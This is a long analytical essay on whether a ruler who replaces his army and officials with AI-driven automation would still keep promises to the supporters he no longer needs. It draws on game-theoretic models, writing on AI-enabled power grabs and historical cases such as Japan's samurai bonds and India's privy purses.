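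A ruler may not live to see 200 senior officers leave, and a patient one can benefit from a good reputation for a long time before losing it. A reputation can also last if everyone sees exactly what the ruler does, because the first breach then exposes him. Firing a whole general staff in a week would be hard to pass off as a series of corruption cases, so reputation probably protects supporters better against a sudden mass breach than a slow one.

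Cripps and colleagues conclude that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing uncertainty about what a player is like. A change of ruler would do that, because people don't yet know the newcomer's character. If machines kept one ruler in office for 40 years, people would have much longer to learn his character.

### A separate reason, or the old sanction

The condition B ≤ δxA has the same form as the rule for supporters who can punish the ruler themselves, under which he keeps a promise no larger than δ times what he would lose if they withdrew. The difference is that here other people withdraw. When a ruler pays his old generals because engineers or bondholders would otherwise leave, he is still keeping his word to avoid a sanction, but the generals do not control that sanction, and the people who do may prefer to keep dealing with him.

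Reputation can hold a ruler to a promise that nobody is trying to enforce when people are unsure whether he is honest and would trust him with their money or their lives only if they thought he was. This helps supporters most early in a reign, while his character is still in doubt, and for as long as he has to keep finding new people who will serve or invest before he pays them. A ruler who had automated his army and administration but still borrowed abroad would have some reason to keep promises that resembled the ones he had made to lenders.

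Some of the ruler's promises to officers would pass that test better than others. Many government bonds include a clause that obliges the borrower to treat creditors equally, and some creditors have used it in court to win full repayment. An officer whose pension was paid in those bonds would share some of the foreign lenders' protection. But lenders would have much less reason to notice if he lost his command.

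## The view that norms, constitutions and courts hold rulers to their word

An officer who can no longer hurt the ruler, and whose fate does not interest lenders, may still have legal rights. The constitution may forbid the ruler to dismiss him without a hearing, or a statute may guarantee his pension. Such a rule could protect him in three ways. People might take a breach as their signal to act together against the ruler. A court might penalize the breach. Or officials, and perhaps the ruler himself, might follow the rule because they think it right or because breaking it never occurs to them. The first two work only if somebody can then harm the ruler, but the third could in principle still protect the officer after he has lost his power.

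### A written rule as a signal

The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that constitutional limits act as red lines that help people coordinate their opposition when a government crosses one (as summarised in Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech, *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, 2018). Meng and colleagues group this argument with Myerson's model of captains at a court and Weingast's earlier work with Douglass North. On all these accounts, written rules constrain a ruler if people expect one another to punish him for breaking them.

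Suppose a ruler has ten corps commanders and would fall if six of them refused his orders. A commander who refuses alone goes to prison. If the ruler quietly removes one of them, each of the others has to guess whether his colleagues see the removal as an abuse or a routine transfer. A law that only the military council may remove a commander makes the guess much easier, which helps the commanders use the strength they have but doesn't add to it. If machines took over so much of the army's work that the ruler would survive even if all ten refused, the commanders could still agree that he had broken the law, but their agreement would no longer threaten his rule.

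Myerson opens his article with lines from Shakespeare's *Richard II*. The king's uncle warns him that he will lose "a thousand well-disposed hearts" if he seizes the inheritance of Henry, Duke of Hereford. Richard himself holds the crown by inheritance, and every nobleman can see that his own estates could be seized too. The warning is serious because the noblemen have armed followers, and Henry later takes the crown with their help.

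In England after 1688, Parliament controlled military funding and granted it one year at a time, so a king who stopped summoning Parliament would soon have had no lawful way to pay his army. Automation would weaken Parliament's control, because soldiers need wages every month, while a king with a full arsenal of machines could go longer without new money. He would still have to pay for power and repairs.

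### Shared expectations or the distribution of power

Myerson thinks that much depends on shared expectations, since the captains in his model could lose trust in their leader at any time. He calls the standards that supporters expect a leader to meet the leader's "personal constitution", and argues that a formal constitution may last only if it is compatible with the personal constitutions of the leaders who hold office under it.

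Boix and Svolik accept that norms could in principle coordinate a rebellion, but they doubt that norms usually determine whether one happens or succeeds, because the stakes are so high. They think the distribution of power and the rewards for changing sides determine this.

The disagreement depends partly on what allies know. Suppose the ruler has stopped paying his allies, a challenger offers 1.5 to anyone who joins him, and joining a failed revolt carries a penalty of 2. If everyone knows the offer, an ally who expects the others to join gains 1.5 by joining too, while an ally who expects them to stay put would lose 0.5 by joining, so he stays put. Either expectation is self-fulfilling, whether the revolt needs half of the allies or nine in ten, and a red line could determine which expectation the allies share.

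If the offers are secret, as Boix and Svolik assume, only one outcome remains possible in each case. At 1.5, the allies rebel if a revolt needs half of them to succeed and stay loyal if it needs 80 per cent.

It is reasonable to assume that plots are secret, but a breach of the constitution is often public. When a ruler cancels a party congress, everyone knows about it and knows that the others know. Shared expectations therefore probably matter more when supporters openly refuse to serve than when they secretly change sides.

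The two theories also differ about what happens if automation takes away most of the supporters' force while every rule stays on paper. Boix and Svolik would expect people to stop following the rules, as happened in Stalin's Politburo. They would also expect two countries with the same balance of power to fare much alike, except that over some range of that balance a working council can save a bargain that would fail without one. On Myerson's view, the two countries could differ for years, depending on whether the captains trusted one another to refuse together. Captains with that trust could hold the ruler to a small promise even if they added only a little to his chances, while much stronger captains who had lost it could hold him to nothing.

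The theories agree that at the end of the process, when the ruler gains nothing from supporters' help, neither a council nor the supporters' trust in one another can protect them.

James Fearon and Patrick Francois describe a similar decline in a 2021 paper that Meng and colleagues summarise. In it, an elite hands power to the voters under a constitution that reserves certain privileges for itself. The voters respect those privileges as long as the elite can still stage a coup. After a long time out of office, the elite may lose its influence over the army, and the voters can then ignore the privileges. An elite that foresees this may refuse to give up power.

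### Courts and the Catch-22

From the 1890s to the 1960s, the Democratic Party dominated the state governments of the American South through voter suppression, coercion and gerrymandering. In 1944 the Supreme Court struck down the party's whites-only primaries in *Smith v. Allwright*. Meng and colleagues use the case to show a court constraining an authoritarian government, because these states had too much to lose from open defiance. The party's dominance still lasted about two more decades.

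The southern states also had a federal government above them. A national ruler has no such superior and may be able to change the law itself. India's former princes, for example, won a Supreme Court case over their government payments in 1970, but Parliament abolished the payments a year later.

A ruler without strong courts cannot easily gain credibility by creating them. Meng and colleagues explain this Catch-22 of weak institutions with a model that Robert Powell, one of the three, published in 2021. A ruler offers an opponent a permanent share of the budget but cannot commit himself not to sabotage the deal after the opponent accepts. Suppose the deal is worth 30 to the opponent if it takes effect and nothing if it is sabotaged, while fighting on is worth 20. The opponent accepts only if he thinks the chance of successful sabotage is no more than one in three. If he thinks it is one in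 two, he keeps fighting, even though an honest deal might have left both of them better off.

Sudan's generals and civilian leaders signed a constitutional charter in 2019. The army took full control in another coup in 2021, and a civil war followed. Bandeira (2024) begins *Constitutions as Credible Constraints on Despots* with this failure and asks what kind of constitution might have held.

Bandeira's answer relies on legislators' ambition rather than on coordination. In his model, a ruler who wants to raise taxes beyond what he promised must get the increase past a legislature. When the ruler falls, a legislator who opposed him may take his place, while those who sided with him fall too, so legislators have a reason to resist. The ruler can bribe enough of them to pass the increase, or repress those who block it. In a chamber of 100 with majority voting, he must bribe 51 or repress 50.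 If the rules required unanimity, he would have to bribe all 100 or repress a single opponent. If one vote were enough, he would need to bribe only one legislator. Bandeira thinks this helps explain why majority rules are so common.

Automated force would weaken both parts of this arrangement. It would make repressing 50 legislators nearly as easy as repressing one. It would also make the ruler less likely to fall. Bandeira assumes that a ruler who breaks his promise falls, as a stand-in for punishment by citizens.

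According to Meng and colleagues, a party that existed before the regime took power typically has its own base, while one founded by a sitting president typically serves him. An old party might therefore protect officers for longer in the early years of automation. But the party's independence comes from members whose cooperation the ruler needs, so it too would weaken as automation made him need them less.

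### Elections that insiders enforce

Voters removed one ruler in sub-Saharan Africa in the 1980s and 11 between 1990 and 1994. Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2015), in *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy*, cite these figures and ask why a ruler would leave office after losing an election in a country with weak institutions and no threat of popular revolt.

In their model, a ruler governs alongside insiders who want his job. In each period, one insider can attempt a coup. If it succeeds, the ruler dies, and if it fails, the plotter dies. The ruler can hand out money and posts to prevent coups, but he cannot share the status and power of being ruler. Elections give insiders a chance of becoming ruler without risking their lives.

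A ruler who loses an election can ignore the result. Voters cannot force him out, but they conclude that he is probably a tyrant and never vote for him again. Insiders then know that he will never leave peacefully, which gives them more reason to attempt a coup. Bidner and colleagues prove that rulers respect elections only if defying the result would provoke coup attempts that they could not buy off.

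Suppose there is one insider and a yearly election that the ruler wins four times in five. Office is worth 100 a year, of which the ruler can give away at most 5, and each man has a 5 per cent chance of dying from other causes each year. Their formulas then give the following values.

| Chance that a coup succeeds | Yearly payment that would prevent coups against a ruler who defied the result | Value to him of staying | Value to him of stepping down |
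|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.7 (more than he can pay) | 190 | 884 |
| 45% | 4.6 | 1,909 | 884 |
| 40% | 0 | 2,000 | 884 |

If a coup has a 50 per cent chance of success, the ruler accepts electoral defeat. At 45 per cent he can buy off the insider, so he stays in power. At 40 per cent the insider would rather wait for him to die than risk his own life, and the ruler keeps everything. A modest improvement in palace security could thus end honest elections while plotters still had a good chance of success. The threshold depends on the other numbers, but if the yearly risk of natural death is 5 per cent, no combination of those numbers sustains elections once coups succeed less than about one time in six.

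Voters still add something that a coin toss could not. If the elite chose the ruler by coin toss and he ignored the result, the insider would have to risk his life to punish him. Both men would prefer to forget the matter and toss again next year. Voters remove that option by refusing to re-elect the ruler.

In this model, the enforcers are ambitious men. An automated palace guard would have no ambition to replace the ruler, who would install it partly to reduce a plotter's chances of success. Machines could still uphold an election if they took orders only from the winner, but this protection would depend on whether a defeated ruler could change their instructions before leaving office.

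### Constitutions that officials enforce

Naqvi and colleagues model democracies in which civil servants and police enforce the constitution. A government announces an unconstitutional policy but gains from it only if the policy lasts into the next period. In between, officials decide whether to cooperate. An official who refuses avoids doing something he thinks illegitimate, but the government may punish him. If the government goes back to obeying the constitution, however, it cannot legally punish him for refusing an unlawful order.

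The official's choice therefore depends on how likely he thinks the government is to return to legality. If the punishment counts as 1 and his dislike of the order as 0.3, he refuses when he thinks the chance of a return is at least 70 per cent. If enough officials think so, their refusals mean the government would lose more than it gained by persisting, so it does return. If they instead expect it to persist, they obey, and it persists.

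The model has the same weakness as the commanders' law, because it works only if the officials' refusal harms the government. Suppose their work is worth 50 to a government that intends to persist, and 40 per cent of them refuse. The government loses 20 in work and another 8 in punishing those who refuse, so it goes ahead with the breach only for a gain above 28. If machines replace three-quarters of the staff and the rest refuse at the same rate, the loss falls to 7. Fewer of the remaining officials would probably refuse, too, because they would see that the government had less reason to back down. The official who needed 70 per cent confidence would obey.

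A developer could train automated officials to reject unlawful orders, and they might refuse more dependably than people because they would have no salary or family to worry about. But Naqvi and colleagues treat officials' dislike of unlawful orders as fixed, and a ruler who controlled the training could change it. With human officials, he would have to carry out purges, as Naqvi and colleagues note that leaders with authoritarian tendencies have done in civil services, armies and courts.

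Court rulings also depend on the officials who carry them out. In 2017 American courts blocked President Trump's order barring citizens of seven countries from entering the United States, and the government gave way without taking that order to the Supreme Court. Border officers then had to admit travellers they had been turning away. If the border gates were automated, the ruling would take effect only when somebody changed their settings.

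### Obedience without a threat

The sociologist Max Weber argued that punishment and reward are not enough to explain obedience. He thought self-interest was too unreliable a bond between a ruler and his staff, and that stable rule also required the staff to believe it was legitimate.

The American armed forces offer some support for this view. Their code of conduct requires soldiers to carry out only lawful orders. When a candidate in the 2016 presidential campaign raised the prospect of unlawful orders, a former senior officer said publicly that the military would refuse them. Nobody gave such orders, so his prediction went untested. Obeying the law may also be the safer course for soldiers, since it protects those who refuse unlawful orders.

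Mexico is a better case because the rule constrained the men at the top. Under the party that ruled for most of the twentieth century, each president served one six-year term, chose his successor and left office. Presidents may have left out of habit, or because they feared what the party would do to them if they stayed. Meng and colleagues point out that these two motives are hard to tell apart, and they leave open whether an autocracy can move from enforcing agreements by armed threat to relying on the rules alone.

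Naqvi and colleagues cite Svolik's finding that confidence in a democracy's survival grows with its age. This fits the idea that people get used to a constitution, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the weakest democracies fail early and the sturdier ones remain. Respect for law does not always save a constitution. Germany's Weimar Republic had well-established legal protections, but Naqvi and colleagues think many of its judges and civil servants probably regarded authoritarian government as the natural state of affairs.

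Automation could eventually show whether a ruler holds hearings for his officers out of habit or fear. If he kept holding them once the officers could no longer harm him, and nobody else would punish him for stopping, fear would not be the reason. But the officers would find out only when they could no longer do anything about it.

Habits also belong to particular people. When software replaces an official who would never have signed an unlawful order, his reluctance is lost unless somebody builds it into the software. The ruler may keep his own habits for longer. A ruler who rose through an army in which nobody lost his command without a hearing may keep holding hearings after they no longer serve any purpose for him. A successor who had never needed the officers' consent would have had much less reason to learn the habit.

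## The view that a ruler's own values would be enough

The calculations so far have assumed that the ruler would rather have 100 than 70. That may be wrong if the other 30 goes to old friends. A ruler may have served with his generals for decades, married into their families or shared a prison cell with them. He may believe that God punishes oath-breakers. If these loyalties or beliefs are strong enough, he will go on paying officers who can no longer hurt him, even if nobody would learn that he had stopped.

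Writers on AI have mostly asked the broader question of whether one person with absolute power would use it well. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) reports that surprisingly many readers of its drafts were optimistic even about a global dictator, believing that in favourable circumstances he would work out what was valuable, come to want it and largely achieve it. The essay itself is much less hopeful. Davidson's rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), leans towards the pessimistic answer in its title. But it allows that a ruler might behave better once his power was secure, because bad people often mistreat others for gain, and a world leader with abundant wealth and technology would have less to gain.

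A ruler can be good to humanity and still break his promises to his supporters, so they are safer with a ruler who is loyal to them than with one who is only benevolent. Forethought distinguishes wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, from caring about a particular person or cause. In its example, someone buying a birthday present for a partner might conclude, after years of reflection, that the partner's interests deserved no special weight. A ruler who became impartial in this way might take back a general's palace and turn it into a hospital, especially if the general had received it for shooting protesters.

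### Promises between strangers

*Promises and Partnership* (2006), by Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg, tests whether people keep promises that nobody can enforce. The first player could end the game with $5 for each player, or trust the second player to decide. The second player could then take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave the first player $12 five times out of six. A first player who got nothing could not tell whether the second had taken the $14 or made an unlucky roll.

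Without messages, 20 of 45 players in the trusted role chose to roll. When players in that role could first send their partner a written message, 28 of 42 rolled. Of the 24 whose messages contained a promise, 18 rolled.

Rolling cost a player $4 of his $14, or 29 per cent, which is close to the 30 out of 100 that a pension costs the ruler. But rolling gave the partner $10 on average, whereas a pension gives its recipients only the 30 that the ruler gives up. Even so, 6 of the 24 players who had made a promise broke it for $4.

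Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt, meaning that people dislike falling short of what they think others expect of them. Christoph Vanberg tested this explanation in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) by giving some players a new partner after everyone had exchanged messages. Many of the new partners had received a promise from somebody else and, not knowing about the switch, expected as much as any other partner. Just over half of the players with such a partner chose the generous option, compared with nearly three-quarters of those still paired with the person they had made a promise to. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word, whatever the other person expects.

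Expectations also seem to matter. Florian Ederer and Alexander Stremitzer found in *Promises and Expectations* (2017) that people who had made a promise behaved more generously when they had reason to think their partner was counting on it.

The distinction matters to officers whose work machines can do. A ruler who cares about keeping his word is bound by it whatever the officers expect, but one who mainly dislikes disappointing people will feel less guilty about breaking a promise to officers who already expect him to stop paying them. Their distrust could then help cause the breach, even if he felt some obligation to them at first.

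These experiments involved small sums, and the players were strangers who had made their promises shortly before deciding whether to keep them. A ruler's ties to his officers may be far stronger. He also has much more to gain by cheating them, and years in which to persuade himself that circumstances have changed.

Some evidence suggests that holding power can wear down honesty. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and three colleagues let leaders decide what they and their followers would earn, and leaders could take more for themselves by choosing options that shrank the group's total. In a first experiment with 478 participants, leaders did this more when they had more followers and more options to choose from. In a second with 240 participants, those who had scored as more honest behaved better initially, but their honesty did not protect them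 from the effect of power. The leaders had made no promises, and a laboratory session is weak evidence about 20 years of rule. Still, the results give supporters a reason not to rely too heavily on the character a ruler showed before taking power.

### Wealth makes some promises cheap

Most people have selfish and altruistic desires, and the selfish ones usually weaken faster as people get richer. Forethought expects that after AI has automated the economy, the people who decide how society develops will be millions or billions of times richer than people are now. Someone with even a weak desire to do good might then spend almost all their wealth on it. The same reasoning suggests that a very rich ruler would keep his promises because he would hardly notice the expense.

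Suppose the ruler's satisfaction each year is the natural logarithm of the spoils he keeps, so every doubling adds the same amount of satisfaction. When spoils are 100, paying out 30 lowers his satisfaction from ln 100 to ln 70, a loss of 0.357. When spoils are 10,000, the same payment lowers it by only 0.003. The table compares him with a ruler who values every extra unit equally, however rich he is.

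| Yearly spoils | Loss from a fixed 30, wants fade | Loss from a 30% share, wants fade | Loss from a fixed 30, wants never fade | Loss from a 30% share, wants never fade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 30 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 0.030 | 0.357 | 30 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.357 | 30 | 3,000 |

Suppose a ruler has logarithmic utility, so each extra unit of spoils matters less to him as his total grows, and keeping his word is worth 0.05 units of utility a year to him. If he has promised his supporters 30 a year, he will break the promise when annual spoils are 100 but keep it once they exceed about 615, even if nobody can punish him for breaking it.

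If he has promised a share of the spoils, though, growth doesn't make him more willing to keep the promise. Giving up 30 per cent lowers his utility by 0.357 at any level of wealth, and the largest share he will ever honour is about 4.9 per cent. Supporters who expect rapid growth would therefore do better to ask for a fixed sum, but a sum of 30 would be 0.3 per cent of the spoils once they had grown to 10,000, down from 30 per cent.

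Wealth also does little to protect promises to share power. A ruler with 10,000 a year will not miss a general's salary, but he may resent the general's veto over foreign policy as much as he ever did. The cheapness of keeping a promise is therefore a much better reason to expect him to go on paying out spoils than to expect him to go on sharing power.

Robot soldiers and policing software might also replace officers while spoils were still close to 100, when keeping the promise would cost the ruler the full 0.357. If spoils then grew by 10 per cent a year, they would take about 19 years to reach 615, and the ruler might stop paying the officers before then.

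### Rulers who always want more

Selfish wants do not have to weaken as a ruler gets richer. Forethought suggests that someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more shrines to himself. He might also want more of something than a rival has, and then no amount would be enough. A ruler with such wants feels the full 30 however rich he becomes.

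A reader commenting on the copy of Davidson's note *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the internet forum LessWrong objects that even people with logarithmic wants are insatiable, because more wealth always makes them slightly better off. That is true, but a ruler who always wants more can still give up 0.003 to satisfy a wish worth 0.05, so the argument that a ruler would lose little by sharing still holds. The reader's stronger point is that people in rich countries keep striving for more and share little of it with strangers.

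The behaviour of billionaires supports this to some extent. Forethought puts their total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 per cent. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Among people in general, Forethought finds very little correlation between wealth and the proportion given away, and the correlation may be negative within rich countries.

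A ruler who gave away 6 per cent of 10,000 would give 600, twenty times what he owed his generals, but the generals would have to compete for it with every other cause he cared about. Charity is also an imperfect comparison, since most of it goes to strangers who have done nothing for the donor. Billionaires' debts to old employees would be a closer comparison, but courts enforce many of those debts, so paying them shows little about conscience.

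A small ruling group might keep a promise that a single ruler with the same feelings would break. Suppose ten men rule together, and each values a unit paid to the old generals at a fifth of a unit he keeps. None would pay alone, because he would lose 1 and gain 0.2. If all ten paid 1, each would lose 1 and gain 2. But each would do better still if only the other nine paid, so they would need some way to make one another contribute.

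This is a small version of the argument in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty abroad. In the essay's example, a million people each value their own projects a thousand times as much as a shared good. Acting separately, they all spend everything on their own projects. If they agree to fund the shared good instead, each gets a million times as much of it as he could fund alone and ends up a thousand times better off by his own standards. A lone dictator has nobody to make that agreement with. The result depends on people's preferences. Some people seem to divide their spending between their own projects and shared ones in fixed proportions, and an agreement would not make them spend more on the shared ones.

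### Who reaches the top

Davidson thinks that people willing to seize power are more likely to have "dark triad" traits, which are narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy. He also argues that whether someone seizes power depends more on how far he respects law, property and cooperation than on his long-term goals. If so, people who gain absolute power will tend to lack the trait that supporters most need in a ruler, which is feeling bound by agreements. A man who wished everyone well could easily lack it too.

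The screening can leave mostly dishonest contenders even when most start out honest. Suppose 80 in 100 would keep a promise nobody could enforce, but each step up requires betraying a patron, and honest contenders are a quarter as likely as the others to take that step. After one step, half of the remaining contenders are honest, and after two steps, one in five is.

These numbers are invented, and some steps to power may favour honest men. As long as supporters can choose whom to follow, they have good reason to prefer a leader who pays his debts, as Myerson's captains do. That tends to select men who seem trustworthy, and some of them are. An heir to a throne, or a ruler who happened to be in office when automation arrived, has not had to betray anyone to get there. The worry that selection favours untrustworthy rulers applies most strongly to a ruler who automates his army to be rid of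 his officers, because that choice is evidence of how he regards them.

Davidson said on AXRP that very many people want more power and that many of them will have a great deal of control over AI by default. If he is right, someone could seize power without being unusually malicious. That makes a seizure more likely, but it also means the person who did it might be closer to average than the dark-triad argument suggests.

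He said in the same interview that leaders who centralise power today have to find ideologies and justifications that their many helpers can accept. A ruler served by obedient machines would not need to. Whether such a ruler kept a promise to an old general would depend on the ruler's conscience alone, whereas a human aide might have refused to draft the order for the general's arrest.

Readers in the LessWrong discussion disagree about whether an all-powerful ruler would want other people around. One argues that Hitler protected his inner circle because he still needed its cooperation, and that he might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone he liked with machines. Another replies that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want, such as love, respect or fear, comes from other people, and that simulations would probably not satisfy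 them. The first reader answers that AI companions could be funnier, kinder and more interesting than human ones, and that a ruler who wants people to cower can get that by being cruel. Neither has direct evidence, since nobody has ever held that much power.

Even if the second reader is right, a wish for company protects some supporters much better than others. No machine can copy the 40 years of memories that an old friend shares with the ruler, but a provincial commander who meets the ruler once a year has no such protection.

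### Cheap to pay but still feared

A ruler may happily pay a general and still fear him. The ruler's fear of being overthrown does not shrink as he gets richer, because he has more to lose.

Suppose the ruler whose wants fade, with δ at 0.9, would live on 1 unit a year if overthrown, which gives a satisfaction of zero. If leaving a particular general free raises the yearly chance of overthrow by one in a thousand, the ruler's expected loss is a thousandth of what all his later years in power are worth.

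| Yearly spoils | Yearly loss from paying the 30 | Yearly loss from the extra risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.357 | 0.041 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.083 |

When spoils are 100, the ruler's main reason for breaking the promise is to save the general's pay. When spoils are 10,000, his main reason is the danger the general poses, which weighs about 28 times as heavily with him as the pay. If he values keeping his word at 0.05, that easily outweighs the pay but not the danger. He might therefore pay the general's pension in full and keep him under house arrest.

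A ruler who represses out of fear can also end up with more to fear. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models rulers who decide whether to repress their opponents and how able an adviser to appoint. The winner of a struggle for power then decides whether to execute the loser. A deposed ruler known for repression would be especially dangerous if he came back, so the new ruler is more likely to kill him. Repression therefore makes a ruler safer now but more likely to be killed if he loses power.

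The frightened ruler then picks advisers who are loyal but less able. An able adviser can tell when the regime is vulnerable, and so when he would gain by misleading the ruler and changing sides, while a less able one cannot tell and stays loyal. Egorov and Sonin mention reports that President Putin has given high government posts to low-ranking security officers and to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. They argue that dictators who stay in power long enough to see it wane replace competent subordinates with loyal ones because they fear losing it.

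Their model is about repressing the opposition, but similar reasoning would apply to a ruler who had jailed one of his own generals. He would have more to fear from the other generals, especially the most capable. That could make a second arrest easier to order, even if he had hated ordering the first.

Machines could eventually remove this motive. In the example with spoils of 10,000, the ruler who values keeping his word at 0.05 a year leaves the general free once the extra risk falls below about one in 1,800 a year. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no reason to jail anyone out of fear, and the hopeful argument in Davidson's note is strongest in that case.

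However, the ruler first has to pass through a period when he no longer needs his officers' help but still has reason to fear them, because they know his habits, his guards and the weak points of his systems. His affection for them has to last through that period, and past rulers have sometimes grown suspicious of powerful subordinates they cared about and purged them.

### Changes of mind and changes of ruler

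A promise that depends on a ruler's own values lasts only while he holds those values and stays in power. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that he dies, loses power or changes his values, the promise has a 54 per cent chance of lasting 20 years and a 30 per cent chance of lasting 40. A general who retires at 50 might need it to last 40 years.

A ruler's beliefs about what he owes people may also change with his interests without his noticing. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which defended polygamy for much of the nineteenth century, until it came under intense pressure from the American government. In 1890 its president reported a divine revelation that the Church should end the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A ruler's sense of duty to his officers may similarly have developed while he depended on them. If it faded once he no longer depended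 on them, he might honestly believe that he now understood his duties better.

Good advice from AI would not reliably prevent this. Forethought expects people who start with similar values to move further apart the longer they reflect, so a ruler who spent decades reflecting with an AI adviser could drift far from the loyalties he formed in the army. Forethought also thinks that many people would reject such advice because they would find their more reflective selves alien, and that they might choose advisers who already shared their outlook, as politicians do now. A stubborn ruler might therefore stay more loyal to his old officers than a thoughtful one would, but govern everyone else worse.

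Eventually someone else takes over. The new ruler inherits machines that work as well for him as they did for the old one, along with pensions owed to people he may never have met. Some heirs would pay out of respect for a father or a patron, but they would not have the friendship with those people that made the original promise credible.

A ruler who was sure of his own feelings but not of his heir's could try to make the promise outlast them both. Hadshar's idea of an AI enforcer that nobody can override would let him do this, and Forethought also suggests that superintelligent AI might make iron-clad contracts possible. The officers would still have to trust that nobody could change the machines. If the ruler refused such a contract, that would not prove he meant to cheat them, because he might refuse only because he could not foresee what he would need the money for. But it would show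 that he did not want to be bound by his current feelings.

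## What happened to past supporters who were no longer needed

If a ruler keeps his promises only because his supporters can hurt him, we would expect him to break them soon after the supporters lose that power. If reputation, law or conscience also gives him reason to keep them, we would expect some promises to last years longer. No past government could replace its supporters with machines, but several replaced them with other people or no longer had work for them. How those governments treated the supporters they no longer needed is evidence about which prediction is better.

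Supporters can stop being useful long before they stop being dangerous, so the cases below date the two separately where they can.

### Soldiers paid off in bonds

Japan's samurai were hereditary warriors who made up about 5 per cent of the population, lived on hereditary stipends and had ruled the country since 1603. In 1868 a group of mostly lower-ranking samurai overthrew the shogun, the country's military ruler, in the Meiji Restoration. The government they founded later took over payment of the stipends from the regional lords. *The Samurai Bond*, by Basco and Tang, puts the cost at between a quarter and a third of all government spending in the years before 1876.

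In 1873 Japan's government began conscripting soldiers from every class and no longer needed a warrior caste. In 1873 and 1874 it let samurai exchange their hereditary stipends for cash and bonds, and about a third of those eligible did so. In 1876, three years after conscription began, it converted all the remaining stipends into bonds worth 173.9 million yen, whether the holders agreed or not. The poorest families received almost as much in interest as they had in stipends, while the richest lost three-quarters of their income. The government's yearly bill for these payments fell to 12.8 million yen, from 34.6 million before the Restoration.

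Riots followed, and then a large revolt in 1877. The conscript army defeated it, and the samurai never again threatened the government. The government still kept its smaller promise, paying interest on the bonds and redeeming all of them by 1906, the end of their thirty-year term. If promises lasted only as long as the threat behind them, it would have cut the bonds too. Inflation soon after the conversion did reduce what the interest could buy, and some holders sold their bonds at a discount.

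The bonds had probably become too useful to cancel. A law of 1876 let banks count them as capital. The number of national banks rose from 6 to 153 in three years, and in 1879 former samurai and nobles supplied 76 per cent of their capital. Only 27 per cent of the bonds, by value, went into national banks, but defaulting would have ruined many of those banks and alarmed other potential lenders to the government. This is an inference, because Basco and Tang study the bonds' effect on economic growth and do not ask why the government honoured them.

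The men who ended the stipends did so even though they came from the same class as the men who lost them. Fellow feeling may help explain why they spared the poorest families, but prudence would explain it equally well. *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, a study of Japan's old elites in this period, emphasises that they had lost their bargaining power in the revolution. They accepted the loss of their income as long as they were treated better than other members of the old elite.

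American officers got a similar exchange on worse terms. The Continental Army fought Britain for independence under a Congress that could not levy taxes. Officers were resigning over late and nearly worthless pay, so on 21 October 1780 Congress promised half-pay for life to those who served until the end of the war. By early 1783 peace was close and Congress had no money to keep the promise. At the army's camp in Newburgh, New York, an anonymous writer urged the officers not to disband until they had justice. George Washington talked them out of it on 15 March. A week later Congress replaced the half-pay with five years' full pay, in money or in securities bearing 6 per cent interest.

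At that rate of interest, the exchange was fair to an officer who expected to live about 16 more years and unfavorable to a younger one. By June 1784 Congress had reduced the army to about 80 men, and the officers no longer had an army to back their claims. The securities lost most of their value, and many officers sold theirs to speculators. An officer who got 15 cents on the dollar ended up with nine months' pay instead of five years' pay.

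In 1790 the new federal government, which could levy taxes, took over the securities and arranged to pay whoever held them close to face value. Congress rejected James Madison's proposal to share the money with the soldiers who had sold theirs. Alexander Hamilton, the Treasury secretary, argued that a nation that wanted to borrow again had to pay the current holders of its debt.

In May 1828 Congress turned to the officers themselves, granting survivors covered by the 1780 promise full pay for life, up to a captain's rate and backdated to 1826. An officer who had been 25 when the war ended was now 70. At 6 per cent interest, a dollar paid in 1828 was worth about seven cents in 1783. By then few officers survived and the country was far richer, so the pensions cost it relatively little. But the old men could not have forced Congress to pay, which makes this some of the better evidence in this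 section that a government may pay out of gratitude.

Both governments cut what they owed to soldiers and then paid bondholders nearly in full. An officer whose pension is paid in government bonds does seem to share lenders' protection, as the argument from reputation suggests, but that protection goes with the bond, so he loses it if he has to sell.

### A promise written into a constitution

When British rule ended in August 1947, about 554 princely states covered 48 per cent of independent India's area and held 28 per cent of its people. Legally, their rulers could join India or Pakistan or stay independent. Almost all signed over defence, foreign affairs and communications to India that month, and most gave up their remaining powers within a few years. In return, the government guaranteed each ruler a privy purse, a yearly tax-free payment, and let the rulers keep their titles and privileges.

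The purses totalled about 58 million rupees a year, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Raghunathrao Ganpatrao Etc. Etc. v. Union of India* (1993), and were due to shrink with each generation. One nawab was entitled to 700,000 rupees a year under an agreement described in a judgment of the Supreme Court of India (2019). V. P. Menon, a senior civil servant closely involved in the mergers, thought the price insignificant compared with what the rulers had lost. He pointed to cash balances of about 770 million rupees, enough to cover the purses for 13 years.

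The princes lost their hold over the government almost as soon as they signed. The small state of Kurundwad merged with India under an agreement of 19 February 1948 and handed over its administration on 8 March. After that its co-ruler, who later sued, had no treasury or police with which to punish a breach. Vallabhbhai Patel, the minister responsible for the mergers, told the assembly drafting the constitution in October 1949 that the rulers had done their part, and that failing to pay them would be "a breach of faith". The assembly wrote the guarantee of payment into the constitution and had the money drawn from a fund without an annual vote in Parliament.

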